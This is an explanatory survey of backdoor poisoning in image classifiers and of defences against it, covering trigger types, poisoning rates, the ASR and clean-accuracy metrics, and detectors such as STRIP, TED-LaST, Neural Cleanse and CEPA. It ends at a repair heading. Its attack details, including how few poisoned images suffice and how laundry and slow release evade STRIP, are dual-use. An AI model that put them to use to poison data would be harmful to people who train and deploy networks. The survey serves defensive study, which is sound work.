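# Defending neural networks against backdoor poisoning: training-level, sample-level and model-level defences

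## What is backdoor poisoning, and how is a defence judged?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that maps any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, to an output an attacker chose in advance. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants this rule solely by altering a small share of the training examples. Someone else then trains a network on the data in the ordinary way, and the network learns the backdoor along with its intended task. The first demonstrations on deep networks date from 2017, and most of the work since then concerns image classifiers.

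Defences can act on the inputs that reach a deployed network, on the finished network, or on the training data. Defences that act on the training data are either passive or active. A passive defence trains a network on the suspect data, letting it learn the backdoor, and then uses that network to find the poisoned examples. An active defence changes the training process so that training on the poisoned data directly produces a clean network.

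### How the rule gets in

An image classifier learns from pictures labelled with their classes. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it can learn to rely on any pattern of pixels that predicts the label.

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small colour training images spread evenly over ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 images from the other nine classes, puts a small chequered square in one corner of each and changes the label to "airplane". The poisoning rate, the share of the training set the attacker has altered, is then 10%, and "airplane" is the target class. A network trained on this data will still recognise an ordinary cat, but it will classify a cat image with the square in its corner as an airplane.

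None of this requires access to the network. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an outsider can put corrupted images on the web for data-harvesting bots to collect, or send them straight to whoever is assembling the dataset. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an insider on a company's data-collection team, who knows neither the design of the network nor the rest of the training set and can only add examples. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), the defender fully controls the training but doesn't know how many examples are poisoned, or which ones.

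Why does ordinary training pick up the attacker's rule along with the real task? Li and colleagues and Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, both answer by splitting the training objective in two. Write $D_c$ for the clean examples, $D_b$ for the poisoned ones, $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss on a single example, a number that is close to zero when the network gives the example's label with confidence and grows as its answer moves away from it. Training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

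$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(f_\theta(x),y) \; + \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} \ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

The first sum is the real task and the second is the backdoor. The person running the training sees only one long sum, with nothing to mark where the backdoor terms begin, and that sum can approach zero only if both parts do. A network with enough parameters can achieve this because the first part fixes the answers for pictures without the square and the second fixes the answers for pictures with it, so they don't conflict.

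The trigger is also the easiest way to satisfy the second part. A poisoned cat image differs from a clean one only in the corner, so a network that goes by the animal will not predict the false label. To fit the false labels, the network could memorise 5,000 separate exceptions or learn the one feature they all share. As Goldblum and colleagues note, the content of the image contradicts the label, and only the trigger, which is easy to learn, connects the image to the label. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned examples tends to drop well before the loss on clean ones, and some active defences rely on this difference.

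### Triggers and labels

The attack just described is called dirty-label because the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. These wrong labels can expose the attack, since a cat labelled "airplane" looks like a mistake to anyone who checks. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct, and the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Five attacks recur in the literature on defences, of which the first three are dirty-label and the last two are clean-label.

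- BadNets uses a patch. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put a few bright pixels or a sticker on the image; with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, their traffic-sign network read 90% of stop signs as speed limits.
- Blend uses an overlay. Chen and colleagues mix a second picture, for instance a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the whole image by the formula $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original, $k$ the pattern and $\alpha$ its strength. The attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training set, where people might look, and raise it when using the backdoor.
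- WaNet uses warping. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image slightly along a fixed, smooth field and add no new content. People who tried to tell altered images from originals were wrong 28% of the time, against less than 8% for each of four older triggers.
- SIG uses a sinusoidal pattern. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a faint ripple of brightness across the image.
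- Narcissus is the most economical of the clean-label attacks. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attacker who needs only some sample images of the target class and alters 0.05% of the training data or less. On a set the size of CIFAR-10 that would be 25 images.

Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant, which follows from the two-part loss. The network can learn to label a picture of an airplane "airplane" from the airplane alone, so it doesn't need the trigger. Barni and colleagues compensated by altering more images. On handwritten digits, with "4" as the target and a faint brightness ramp instead of the ripple, the attack succeeded 23% of the time when they altered 20% of the training images of that digit, and 67% of the time when they altered 30%. The attacker can't simply alter every training image of a 4, because the network may then come to treat the trigger as necessary and misread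 ordinary 4s.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) describes an attack that distorts target-class images so that they still look right to a person but are hard for a network to classify, then adds the trigger, which becomes easier to learn than the image itself. *Narcissus* reports success rates 30 to 64 times those of earlier clean-label attacks. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the earlier attacks must have scored about 3% or less in that comparison, so the multiple reflects their weakness at tiny poisoning rates as much as the new attack's strength.

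### How little poison is enough

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker in the CIFAR-10 example alters 250 images instead of 5,000. Li and colleagues tried six attacks on CIFAR-10 at a range of rates and found that four came close to 100% success at just 0.5%. Their results for undefended networks at two higher rates show how the attacks differ. Besides attacks already described, they used Trojan, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons; Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image; and CL, a clean-label attack from the group that published *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

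| Attack | Labels | Success at 10% poisoning | Success at 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | dirty | 100% | 99.5% |
| Trojan | dirty | 100% | 97.1% |
| Blend | dirty | 100% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic | dirty | 100% | 99.9% |
| SIG | clean | 99.5% | 62.1% |
| CL | clean | 99.8% | 54.4% |

Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that practitioners commonly apply to training images, because augmentation weakens backdoors. This favours the attacker, so the exact threshold may well be higher in an ordinary training run. But Chen and colleagues also found a low threshold. They needed 57 poisoned images, with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, to get more than 90% success against a face-recognition network with a dataset of about 600,000 images.

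These numbers are bad news for a defender who hopes to filter the data. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the 5,000 poisoned images in the 10% example and throws out no clean ones. It leaves 250 poisoned images among 45,250, a poisoning rate of about 0.55%, at which most of the attacks that Li and colleagues tried would still work almost every time. Guo and colleagues score detectors by the share of poisoned examples they catch and the share of clean ones they let through. Both are worth knowing, but even when the catch rate is high, someone has to train a network on the remaining data and test it to find out whether it is safe.

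### Two scores, and why both are needed

The resulting network is tested in two ways. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class, and the defender wants it low. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and the defender wants it as high as it would have been without the attack or the defence.

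Measuring clean accuracy is not enough to detect a backdoor, because the attack is designed to leave that accuracy nearly unchanged. When Gu and colleagues poisoned a digit classifier with a single bright pixel, its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and they concluded that testing a network on held-out clean data cannot reveal the problem. The loss can be larger, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where BadNets poisoning at 10% lowered clean accuracy from 89.1% to 85.4%. But a user with no cleanly trained network for comparison would still have trouble noticing the drop.

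ASR alone can be just as misleading. If the target class is "airplane", a network that labels every picture "frog" has a perfect ASR of zero, but its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. Real defences fail in a similar but milder way when they damage the network until neither the backdoor nor the real task works properly. A low ASR also doesn't show whether triggered inputs are classified correctly. If the network now classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a yield sign, the attack no longer counts as a success, but the answer is still wrong.

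Papers define ASR differently, and the difference matters when the ASR is low. Guo and colleagues exclude test images of the target class, since a network without a backdoor assigns those to the target class anyway. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over all test inputs, so a network without a backdoor would score around 10% on CIFAR-10. An ASR of 10% on that dataset can therefore mean that a defence fully succeeded, under the second definition, or that the backdoor still works on one in ten images, under the first.

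Since a defender seldom knows whether the data contain any poison, a defence should also be tested on clean data. Li and colleagues did this with fine-pruning, an older defence that removes neurons which stay mostly inactive on clean inputs. On a network with no backdoor, it lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 85.1%.

### Attacks that do not come through the data

Data poisoning is only one way to plant a backdoor. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who poison the training data, attackers who also manipulate the training procedure, and attackers who directly change the parameters of the finished network. Training-level defences address the first kind, since they assume that the trainer is honest.

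Some standard attacks assume that the attacker also controls training. Gu and colleagues originally imagined a malicious contractor to whom a user outsources all of the training, although their trigger works through the data alone. Nguyen and Tran also assume that the attacker runs the training, and their method uses that control. They warp and relabel 10% of the images, then warp another 20% with randomly disturbed versions of the warping field and keep the correct labels, so that the network responds only to the exact warp they chose. Without this second step, the network learnt pixel-level artefacts of the warping, and an existing detector could expose it.

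Studies of training-level defences often convert such an attack into a fixed set of poisoned images. Li and colleagues did so with Dynamic, using the generator its inventors had already trained. This is a reasonable way to get varied triggers, but a defence that stops the converted attack has not necessarily been tested against the original at full strength.

Other attacks leave the training data untouched. Abbasi and colleagues list attacks that alter a published network's parameters before others download it, and hardware attacks that flip individual bits of a network in memory. Because this tampering happens after training, inspecting the training set will not detect it and a safer training procedure will not prevent it. Someone who receives a trained network of unknown origin cannot tell how a backdoor got into it, so model-level defences have to handle every method of insertion.

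## How are defences classified by what the defender knows and controls?

A defender who suspects a backdoor might have only the network's outputs for given inputs, or the network itself, or the whole training set and the freedom to train on it in any way. This access determines which defences are possible, so it is a natural basis for classifying them. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences into three levels by the defender's "available knowledge and operational scope".

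- Sample-level defences act after deployment. The defender examines inputs as they arrive and looks for a trigger.
- Model-level defences act before deployment. The defender examines the finished network and looks for a backdoor.
- Training-level defences require access to the training set. Passive and active defences both belong here.

### Where the three levels come from

The division goes back to the 2021 overview by Guo and colleagues, which distinguishes the data level, the model level and the training dataset level. They start from how much of the training the attacker controls, and explain this using three characters: Eve, the attacker; Alice, who trains the network; and Bob, who uses it.

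Under full control, Eve trains the network herself, perhaps because Bob lacked the computing power and outsourced the job to her. Bob can act only after he receives the finished network, when he can look for the trigger in the inputs or for the backdoor in the network. Under partial control, Alice trains the network honestly, and Eve can only insert altered examples into her training data. Bob has the same options as before, but Alice can also check the training examples, so training-level defences exist only under partial control.

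For each level, Guo and colleagues define a detector with a binary output. At the data level, the detector takes a test input $x^{ts}$. At the model level, it takes the network $\mathcal{F}_\theta$. At the training dataset level, it takes a training example $x^{tr}$ or the entire training set. A removal step can follow, in which the defender strips the trigger from the input, repairs the network, or deletes the suspect examples and trains a new network on the rest.

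The 2025 wording by Guo, Pintor and colleagues is wider than the overview's in one respect, but it is narrower in that it mentions only detection at the sample and model levels. The overview also allows for removal at these levels, including removal without detection, where Bob processes every input or every network as a precaution. He then has to keep the changes small, because most of what he processes will be clean.

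The 2025 wording is wider at the training level, and this difference matters more. In the overview's definition, Alice finds the poisoned examples, filters them out and trains again, which describes a passive defence. The definition has no obvious place for a method that keeps the poison in the data and changes the training so that the network doesn't learn the backdoor. Guo, Pintor and colleagues require only that the defender has access to the training set, so their definition also covers active defences. They needed the wider definition because their paper proposes one active defence and compares it with eight others.

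### What the defender must hold

*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists the inputs and outputs of each kind of defence. The table below combines that list with the access requirements in the 2021 overview and the passive and active split from 2025.

| Defence | What the defender must hold | Trusted clean data | When it acts | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
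| Sample-level | Run-time inputs and the network's outputs; for some methods also its parameters and inner activations | Usually | While the network is in use | A rejected input, or an input without its trigger |
| Model-level, detection | The network's parameters; for a few methods, queries are enough | Usually | After training, before deployment | A verdict on the network, sometimes with the target class |
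| Model-level, repair | The network's parameters and the ability to change them | Usually | After training, before deployment | A repaired network |
| Training-level, passive | The training set, and a network trained on it that the defender can examine | Sometimes | After a first training run, before the final one | A filtered training set, and a clean network after retraining |
| Training-level, active | The training set and control of the training procedure | Sometimes | During training | A clean network |

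The requirements vary a good deal within a row. The 2021 overview compares six run-time defences. Three need the network's parameters or inner activations, and the other three need only its outputs. Four of the six also need clean images. In one of the output-only methods, the defender trains a second network on part of the original training set and flags any input on which the two networks disagree, so a user who never had the training data can't run it as described. Another run-time detector, *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), needs access to the network's internals because it tracks each input through all the convolutional and fully connected layers. It compares each input with 200 clean images per class, which comes to 2,000 images on CIFAR-10.

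The amount of trusted clean data can also vary widely between defences. The active defence that Guo, Pintor and colleagues propose uses ten images per class, or 100 on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues describe an early repair method, tested on handwritten digits, that used a clean set about a fifth the size of the whole dataset.

The number of trusted images a defender has can determine whether a defence works. In confusion training, the defender adds randomly mislabelled clean images to the training set, which disrupts learning of the real task and makes the poisoned examples easier to spot. When Guo, Pintor and colleagues gave this method 2,000 trusted images, it found nearly all the poison, and the resulting network had a clean accuracy above 91% and an attack success rate (ASR) below 9%. With 100 trusted images, clean accuracy was below 88% for every attack they tried, and below 80% for an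 attack that hides its poison among correctly labelled images carrying the same trigger.

Wu and colleagues list clean data as optional for defences applied to trained networks, whereas Guo and colleagues write that all the model-level methods they review assume it. Goldblum and colleagues describe an exception, DeepInspect, in which the defender reconstructs a substitute for the training data from the network itself. Most defenders will still need some real clean images, at least to check that a repair has not ruined the network's accuracy.

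In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) object that many methods assume access to clean examples from the original training set. People who download a public network seldom have these. The review suggests that defences should instead use images that resemble the training data but are not part of it.

Papers also use the usual terms for access differently. To Guo and colleagues, a white-box defender can read the network's parameters and activations, while a black-box defender sees only inputs and outputs. Abad and colleagues reserve "white-box" for a defender who also has the training data and knows the training algorithm, and would call a defender with the parameters but not the data "grey-box". In the 2025 paper by Guo, Pintor and colleagues, "white-box" describes an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. When a defence is said to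 work "in the white-box setting", readers therefore have to check whether the term refers to the defender or the attacker, and what that party can access.

### Other ways to sort the same methods

Wu and colleagues sort defences into five stages by when they act in a network's life. The pre-training stage includes the search for poisoned training examples, which is roughly passive defence, and the training stage includes most active defences. The post-training stage corresponds to the model level and the inference stage to the sample level. Only the deployment stage has no counterpart among the three levels, because it concerns attackers who tamper with the parameters of a network already installed on a device.

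Their training stage also includes a defender whom the three levels don't cover. In federated learning, many participants train a shared network on data they keep to themselves, and a central server combines their updates. The server has some control over training, because it can ignore a suspicious participant or shrink an unusual update. But it never sees the training examples, whereas a defender who controls training usually has the data as well. Guo and colleagues left federated learning out of their overview.

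Goldblum and colleagues sort defences by whether they detect poisoning, repair a poisoned network, or train a network in a way that resists the poison. Their detection category spans all three levels because it includes detecting poisoned inputs, training examples and networks. The methods in it have quite different requirements. Spectral Signatures (2018) finds poisoned training examples by their unusual latent representations. With STRIP, the defender blends an incoming image with clean ones and treats the image as suspicious if the network's prediction hardly changes.

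STRIP needs only queries to the model and some clean images, so a defender who outsourced all the training can still use it. Goldblum and colleagues write that detection methods including STRIP and Spectral Signatures rely on access to the poisoned training data and are no use to such a defender. This is true of Spectral Signatures but not of STRIP, which they themselves describe as detecting triggers in deployed models.

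Mo and colleagues sort defences into model-level, label-level and sample-level, according to what the defender analyses. The label level includes methods that reconstruct a possible trigger, which the 2021 overview treats as model-level. The sample level includes any method that picks out individual malicious samples, such as STRIP and SCAn. SCAn separates clean from poisoned examples by the statistics of their latent representations. Wu and colleagues list it among methods for cleaning a training set, and Guo, Pintor and colleagues list it among passive defences.

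"Data-level" also has more than one meaning. In the 2021 overview, it refers only to inputs at run time. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for filtering "at either the training or testing stage", which includes both Spectral Signatures and STRIP. A defence described as "sample-level" or "data-level" may therefore require the training set or not, depending on how the author uses the term.

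Abad and colleagues use a simpler timeline of pre-training, in-training and post-training, and they define each stage by what the defender can do. A post-training defender took no part in training but can analyse and modify the trained model. This definition puts model-level defences in the same group as Scale-Up, which detects suspicious inputs at run time. They separately label each defence online or offline, depending on whether it works while the network is running.

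Spectral Signatures appears at different stages in different timelines because the timelines have one training run and the method has two. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, scores each training example by how unusual its latent representation is within its class, removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again. Wu and colleagues classify the method as pre-training, which makes sense if "training" means the run that produces the final network. Abad and colleagues classify it as in-training, which is also defensible because they define a pre-training defender as one who has not yet started to train, and Spectral Signatures needs a trained network to score the examples.

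Active defences can be just as hard to classify. In anti-backdoor learning, the defender first isolates suspected examples and later makes the network unlearn them. Wu and colleagues discuss the isolation step under pre-training and the full method under training. They also list confusion training under pre-training, as a way of detecting poison, although Guo, Pintor and colleagues count it as an active defence.

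The next table shows where each scheme puts the same four activities.

| Source | Checking run-time inputs | Checking or repairing a finished network | Finding poisoned examples with a trained network | Training a clean network directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2021 overview | Data level | Model level | Training dataset level | Outside the definition |
| Wu and colleagues | Inference | Post-training | Pre-training | Training |
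| Goldblum and colleagues | Detection | Detection or repair | Detection | Robust training |
| Abad and colleagues | Post-training | Post-training | In-training, for Spectral Signatures | In-training |
| Mo and colleagues | Sample level | Model or label level | Sample level, for SCAn | No category |
| Xiang and colleagues | Data level | Model level | Data level | No category |

Someone with a particular network or dataset first needs to know which methods are possible, and classifying defences by access is the most direct way to find out. The other schemes are also valid, and a timeline may well be a better guide for planning a development process.

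### Three defenders

A firm that scrapes images from the web and trains a classifier on them from scratch is both Alice and Bob. It holds the training set, controls the training, can inspect the finished network and sees every input, so it can run defences at all three levels. It can also combine them, for example by using an active defence during training and then testing the trained network for a backdoor.

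The only thing the firm may lack is trusted clean data. It can't set aside some of the scraped images, because these might be poisoned too. At ten verified images per class, it needs 100 images for a ten-class classifier, but 10,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, a large standard dataset. Checking scraped images by eye will not reliably catch a clean-label image with a faint trigger, so the firm would do better to photograph the objects itself or get pictures from an unrelated source.

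How the firm labels its images also affects which defence it should choose. If its own staff assign the labels, an outsider can't choose them and is mostly limited to clean-label attacks. If it takes labels from the captions or tags that come with the images, the attacker can write those too, and so can also use dirty-label attacks. Some active defences stop only one of these two types. Guo, Pintor and colleagues tested one that stops dirty-label attacks and found that a clean-label attack still succeeded more than 89% of the time.

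A second firm downloads a trained network from a public repository. It has the parameters but no training set, which rules out both passive and active training-level defences. Even if the publisher names a public dataset, the firm can't be sure the publisher used an unaltered copy. The firm could train its own network on that dataset, but it would then be in the same position as the firm that scrapes images and would have gained little from the download.

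The firm can still use model-level and sample-level defences, including methods that read the network's parameters and inner activations. It can test the network and discard it if the test indicates a backdoor, try to repair it, or check inputs once it is in use. Nearly all of these defences require clean images similar to those the network was trained for, which the firm must collect itself. Abad and colleagues regard this situation as the worst case for a defender, because the attack has already succeeded before the defender gets involved.

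Many firms do some of both by fine-tuning a downloaded network on images they scraped. A backdoor could come from either the network or the images. Filtering the images does not remove a backdoor already in the network, so these firms need a model-level defence before training and a training-level defence during it.

A third firm sends its data to a closed fine-tuning service, which trains a network and lets the firm query it. Abad and colleagues, who mention OpenAI's closed models as an example, point out that such a customer can neither control the training nor inspect the network. The firm's position is the reverse of the server's in federated learning, because the firm has the data but doesn't control the training.

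The firm can still run query-only defences at the sample level, but they require extra queries. With STRIP, the firm would blend each incoming image with every image in its clean set. Guo and colleagues report that 100 clean images are enough for high precision, so if the service charges per query, the firm would pay for 100 extra queries for each image it checks. Another method in the overview takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and its inventors used 22 copies. STRIP also needs the probability the network gives to each class, so it won't work in its standard form if the service returns only the winning label.

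At the model level, the firm cannot use repair methods that change the parameters or detectors that read them. A few detectors need only outputs. For one of these, MNTD, the defender trains a collection of clean and backdoored networks, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their outputs on a chosen set of images. Goldblum and colleagues note that it appears to detect backdoors even in network designs that were not in the collection. The firm could apply MNTD through queries alone, but only after training the collection and the classifier. If the service accepts a second job, the firm could also attempt a crude repair by having the network fine-tuned again on trusted clean images. It could not control how the service does this, and Guo and colleagues judge fine-tuning alone to be generally unsatisfactory for removing backdoors.

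At the training level, the firm can run a passive defence before it uploads anything, but not an active one, because it can't change the training procedure. It would train its own smaller network on the data, use that network to look for poisoned examples, and send the service the remaining data. This should work to the extent that the poison affects the smaller network in the same way as the service's network. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the network from which the service starts.

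The service could run an active defence, since it has the data and controls the training. The customer would find it hard to check the result. They could measure clean accuracy by querying the model with ordinary test images, but they would need to know the trigger to measure the ASR.

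## What can a defender do without the training data?

A firm that downloads a trained network can still screen its inputs, test it for a backdoor or try to repair it. Each method relies on a side effect of the backdoor. For example, the trigger may determine the network's prediction regardless of what else is in the image, or changing a handful of pixels may be enough to make the network predict the target class. An attacker who knows which side effect the defender is looking for can try to weaken it.

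### Screening inputs with STRIP

STRIP, the blending test that Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies on the strength of the trigger. Blending an ordinary image of a cat with clean images of trucks or frogs makes the network's predictions uncertain. But if the incoming image carries a trigger that survives the blending, the network confidently assigns nearly every blend to the target class.

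The defender measures this uncertainty as entropy. Write $p_{n,c}$ for the probability that the network gives to class $c$ on the $n$-th of $N$ blends, each made with a different clean image. The score of the incoming image $x$ is the average

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}.$$

The entropy of the prediction for a blend is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, and about 3.3 bits when it spreads the probability evenly over ten classes.

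Suppose the network gives every blend of a triggered image a 98% probability of "airplane" and 2% of "cat". The score is 0.14 bits. For an ordinary cat image, suppose half the blends get probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which is 1.49 bits, and the other half get 80% and 20%, which is 0.72 bits. The average is 1.10 bits. To set a threshold, the defender scores some clean images and picks a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, fall below. If that value is 0.3 bits, the defender rejects the triggered image and accepts the cat, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

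This works well against a simple trigger. Mo and colleagues tested STRIP on a CIFAR-10 network with a 6×6-pixel square as the trigger. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were triggered, was 95.3%. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of triggered images caught, was 97.3%. These figures imply that it caught about 99% of the triggered images.

They also tried attacks that weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. One trick, which they call laundry, adds triggered training images that keep their correct labels. Another, slow release, puts only part of the trigger in each poisoned training image, and the attacker uses the complete trigger only on the finished network. Two existing attacks combine these tricks. Adap-Blend uses pieces of a faint overlay, and Adap-Patch uses several small patches. By the same calculation, STRIP caught about 4% of the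 triggered images under Adap-Blend and about 1% under Adap-Patch. The trigger no longer determines the prediction by itself, so blending in another picture is enough to change the prediction.

STRIP can also fail when a trigger's effect depends on the source class. Its F1 score fell to 8.7% when the attacker used one trigger to send two source classes to two different targets, perhaps because blending obscures the source class that the backdoor depends on. But the score rose back to 94.6% when the attacker added laundry. This rise is hard to explain if laundry makes detection harder, so single results in this comparison deserve some caution.

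### Following an input through the layers

Mo and colleagues' detector, TED-LaST, relies on how an input's latent representation changes between the early and late layers of the network. If a trigger makes the network classify a cat image as an airplane, the image's representation should resemble those of other cats in the early layers and move towards those of airplanes only later. The representation of an ordinary airplane image should move less because it starts closer to those of other airplanes.

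To measure this, the defender takes a set of clean labelled images and records their representations at every layer. For an incoming image $x$ that the network classifies as an airplane, the defender sorts the clean images at layer $l$ by their distance from $x$ and notes the position of the nearest airplane in the list. This position is the rank $K_l(x)$. Over a network with $N$ layers, the total change in rank is

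$$\mathrm{CTD}(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N-1}\left|K_{l+1}(x)-K_l(x)\right|.$$

In an invented example with five layers, a clean airplane image might have ranks of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, for a total change of 3. A cat image with the trigger might have ranks of 60, 45, 20, 3 and 1, for a total change of 59. Mo and colleagues found higher totals for triggered images than for clean images of the target class under every attack they plotted, though the two distributions can overlap.

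The detector uses the whole list of ranks, and the total only illustrates the idea. Its predecessor, TED, from largely the same group, also used the whole list. TED learns what normal lists look like from clean images of all classes together. This makes its definition of normal too broad, because a cat image with a trigger can pass if its ranks would be normal for any one class. TED-LaST has a separate outlier detector for each predicted class, so it compares an image classified as an airplane only with airplane images. When Mo and colleagues added clean images of other classes to the reference set, detection got worse, and it dropped most when they added the first one.

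TED-LaST also gives more weight to informative layers. At each layer, the defender links every clean image to its nearest neighbours and calculates how much more often the links stay within a class than they would by chance. This quantity is called modularity. The defender rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each rank by the result:

$$\mathrm{TED}^*(x)=\left[w_1K_1(x),\,\dots,\,w_NK_N(x)\right].$$

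The layer that separates the class least well gets a weight of zero. Weighting helped most with triggered images whose ranks changed little, which are the hardest to detect.

The table gives F1 scores on CIFAR-10. The combined attack uses laundry, slow release and a mapping in which the target depends on both the source class and the trigger's strength.

| Attack | STRIP | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
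| Plain square patch | 97.3% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 8.2% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Adap-Patch | 1.9% | 79.3% | 92.9% |
| Combined attack | 11.9% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

TED-LaST also performed well on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, with F1 scores from 87.1% to 98.1% across twelve attack settings. Stealth also had drawbacks for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the combined attack succeeded 84.1% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the plain patch, and the network's clean accuracy was 78.8% instead of 86.4%. But these attacks combine general methods of hiding a trigger, and a trigger optimised to keep TED-LaST's weighted ranks normal would be a harder test.

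The scores also depend on how common triggered inputs are. Mo and colleagues tested TED-LaST against Adap-Blend on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images, and their figures imply that it caught about 934 triggered images and wrongly flagged about 60 clean ones. If only one input in a thousand carried a trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector would catch 93 of the 100 triggered ones and also flag about 6,000 clean ones, so only 1.5% of its alarms would be real. Someone who has to check every flagged image would probably want a stricter threshold, which would let more triggered images through.

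Even a good detector leaves the backdoored network in place. At the catch rate above, an attacker who tries fifteen different triggered images can expect one of them to get past. The defender has to keep the detector running for as long as the network is in use, and it doesn't provide a correct label for the images it rejects. That may be acceptable at a door with a guard nearby, but a car approaching a stop sign has to recognise the sign.

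### Searching a finished network for a trigger

A defender who has the network's parameters can look for a backdoor before using it. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, does this by trying to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $t$, the defender asks how small a patch would send every clean image to $t$. The patch consists of a mask $m$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$ of colours. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The defender solves

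$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1,$$

where $X$ is the set of clean images, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries. The first term rewards patches that produce class $t$, and the second rewards small ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

For each class, the defender can search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every picture to that class, then check whether one of these patches is abnormally small. In a clean network, getting every picture classified as an airplane usually takes a large patch, since the patch has to override whatever else is in the picture. In a network with a backdoor to "airplane", the trigger already does this with a few pixels, so the search should find the trigger or something equally small.

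Suppose the mask sizes for the ten CIFAR-10 classes are 8 for "airplane" and 42, 47, 50, 53, 55, 58, 61, 66 and 70 for the others. The median is 54. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 46, 12, 7, 4, 1, 1, 4, 7, 12 and 16, and the median of these is 7. This second median is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve, and gives 10.4. The anomaly index for "airplane" is therefore

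$$\frac{|8-54|}{10.4}\approx 4.4.$$

The usual threshold is 2, so the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor with "airplane" as its target. The next smallest mask, of size 42, has an index of only 1.2. The mask of size 70 has an index of 1.5, but a large mask wouldn't be suspicious anyway.

The test uses medians because an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. With the ordinary standard deviation, the airplane mask would be only 2.6 deviations below the mean. With ten values, no score computed that way can exceed 3, however extreme the outlier. Medians avoid this problem as long as most of the classes are normal. If an attacker planted backdoors targeting six of the ten classes, most masks would be small and the test would miss them.

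Neural Cleanse also assumes that the attacker blends or pastes a pattern into the image. A warp like WaNet's moves each pixel by an amount that depends on its position, so no fixed patch reproduces it. *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that detectors of this kind may fail when the attacker inserts the trigger in a way they don't model. The paper's detector, CEPA, avoids this assumption by looking for a common effect inside the network.

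In CEPA, the defender computes a separate small change $\delta_x$ for each clean image, while requiring that all the changes shift the representation at some inner layer $f$ by roughly the same vector $\mu$:

$$\min_{\delta,\mu}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(-\log p_t(x+\delta_x)+\lambda\lVert f(x+\delta_x)-f(x)-\mu\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of clean images from the other classes and $p_t$ is the probability of class $t$. A warp changes each image differently, but the network has learnt to recognise it as a single trigger, so the shift it causes at an inner layer should be similar for all images. The defender looks for a class where this shift is unusually consistent or unusually large, again using the MAD.

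Li and colleagues tested CEPA on CIFAR-10 with ten clean images per class. At the network's fifth layer, the size of the shift gave anomaly scores of 27.5 for a patch trigger, 7.1 for WaNet, 7.5 for a faint chessboard pattern and 7.3 for an overlay, against 0.5 for a clean network. At layer 13, CEPA missed the chessboard pattern, with scores below 0.4. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking several layers and reporting a backdoor if any score reaches 2. Checking more layers also raises the chance of a false alarm. At layer 13, the clean network scored 2.02 for consistency, enough to count as backdoored under this rule, though Li and colleagues call the result borderline.

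The search is also slow. CEPA took about two hours for a CIFAR-10 network that had taken 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours for a network with 100 classes. A firm without the training set may accept this, since it can't train its own network. The results also come from CEPA's own inventors, who tested it on a few networks, and independent tests are stricter.

### Repairing the network
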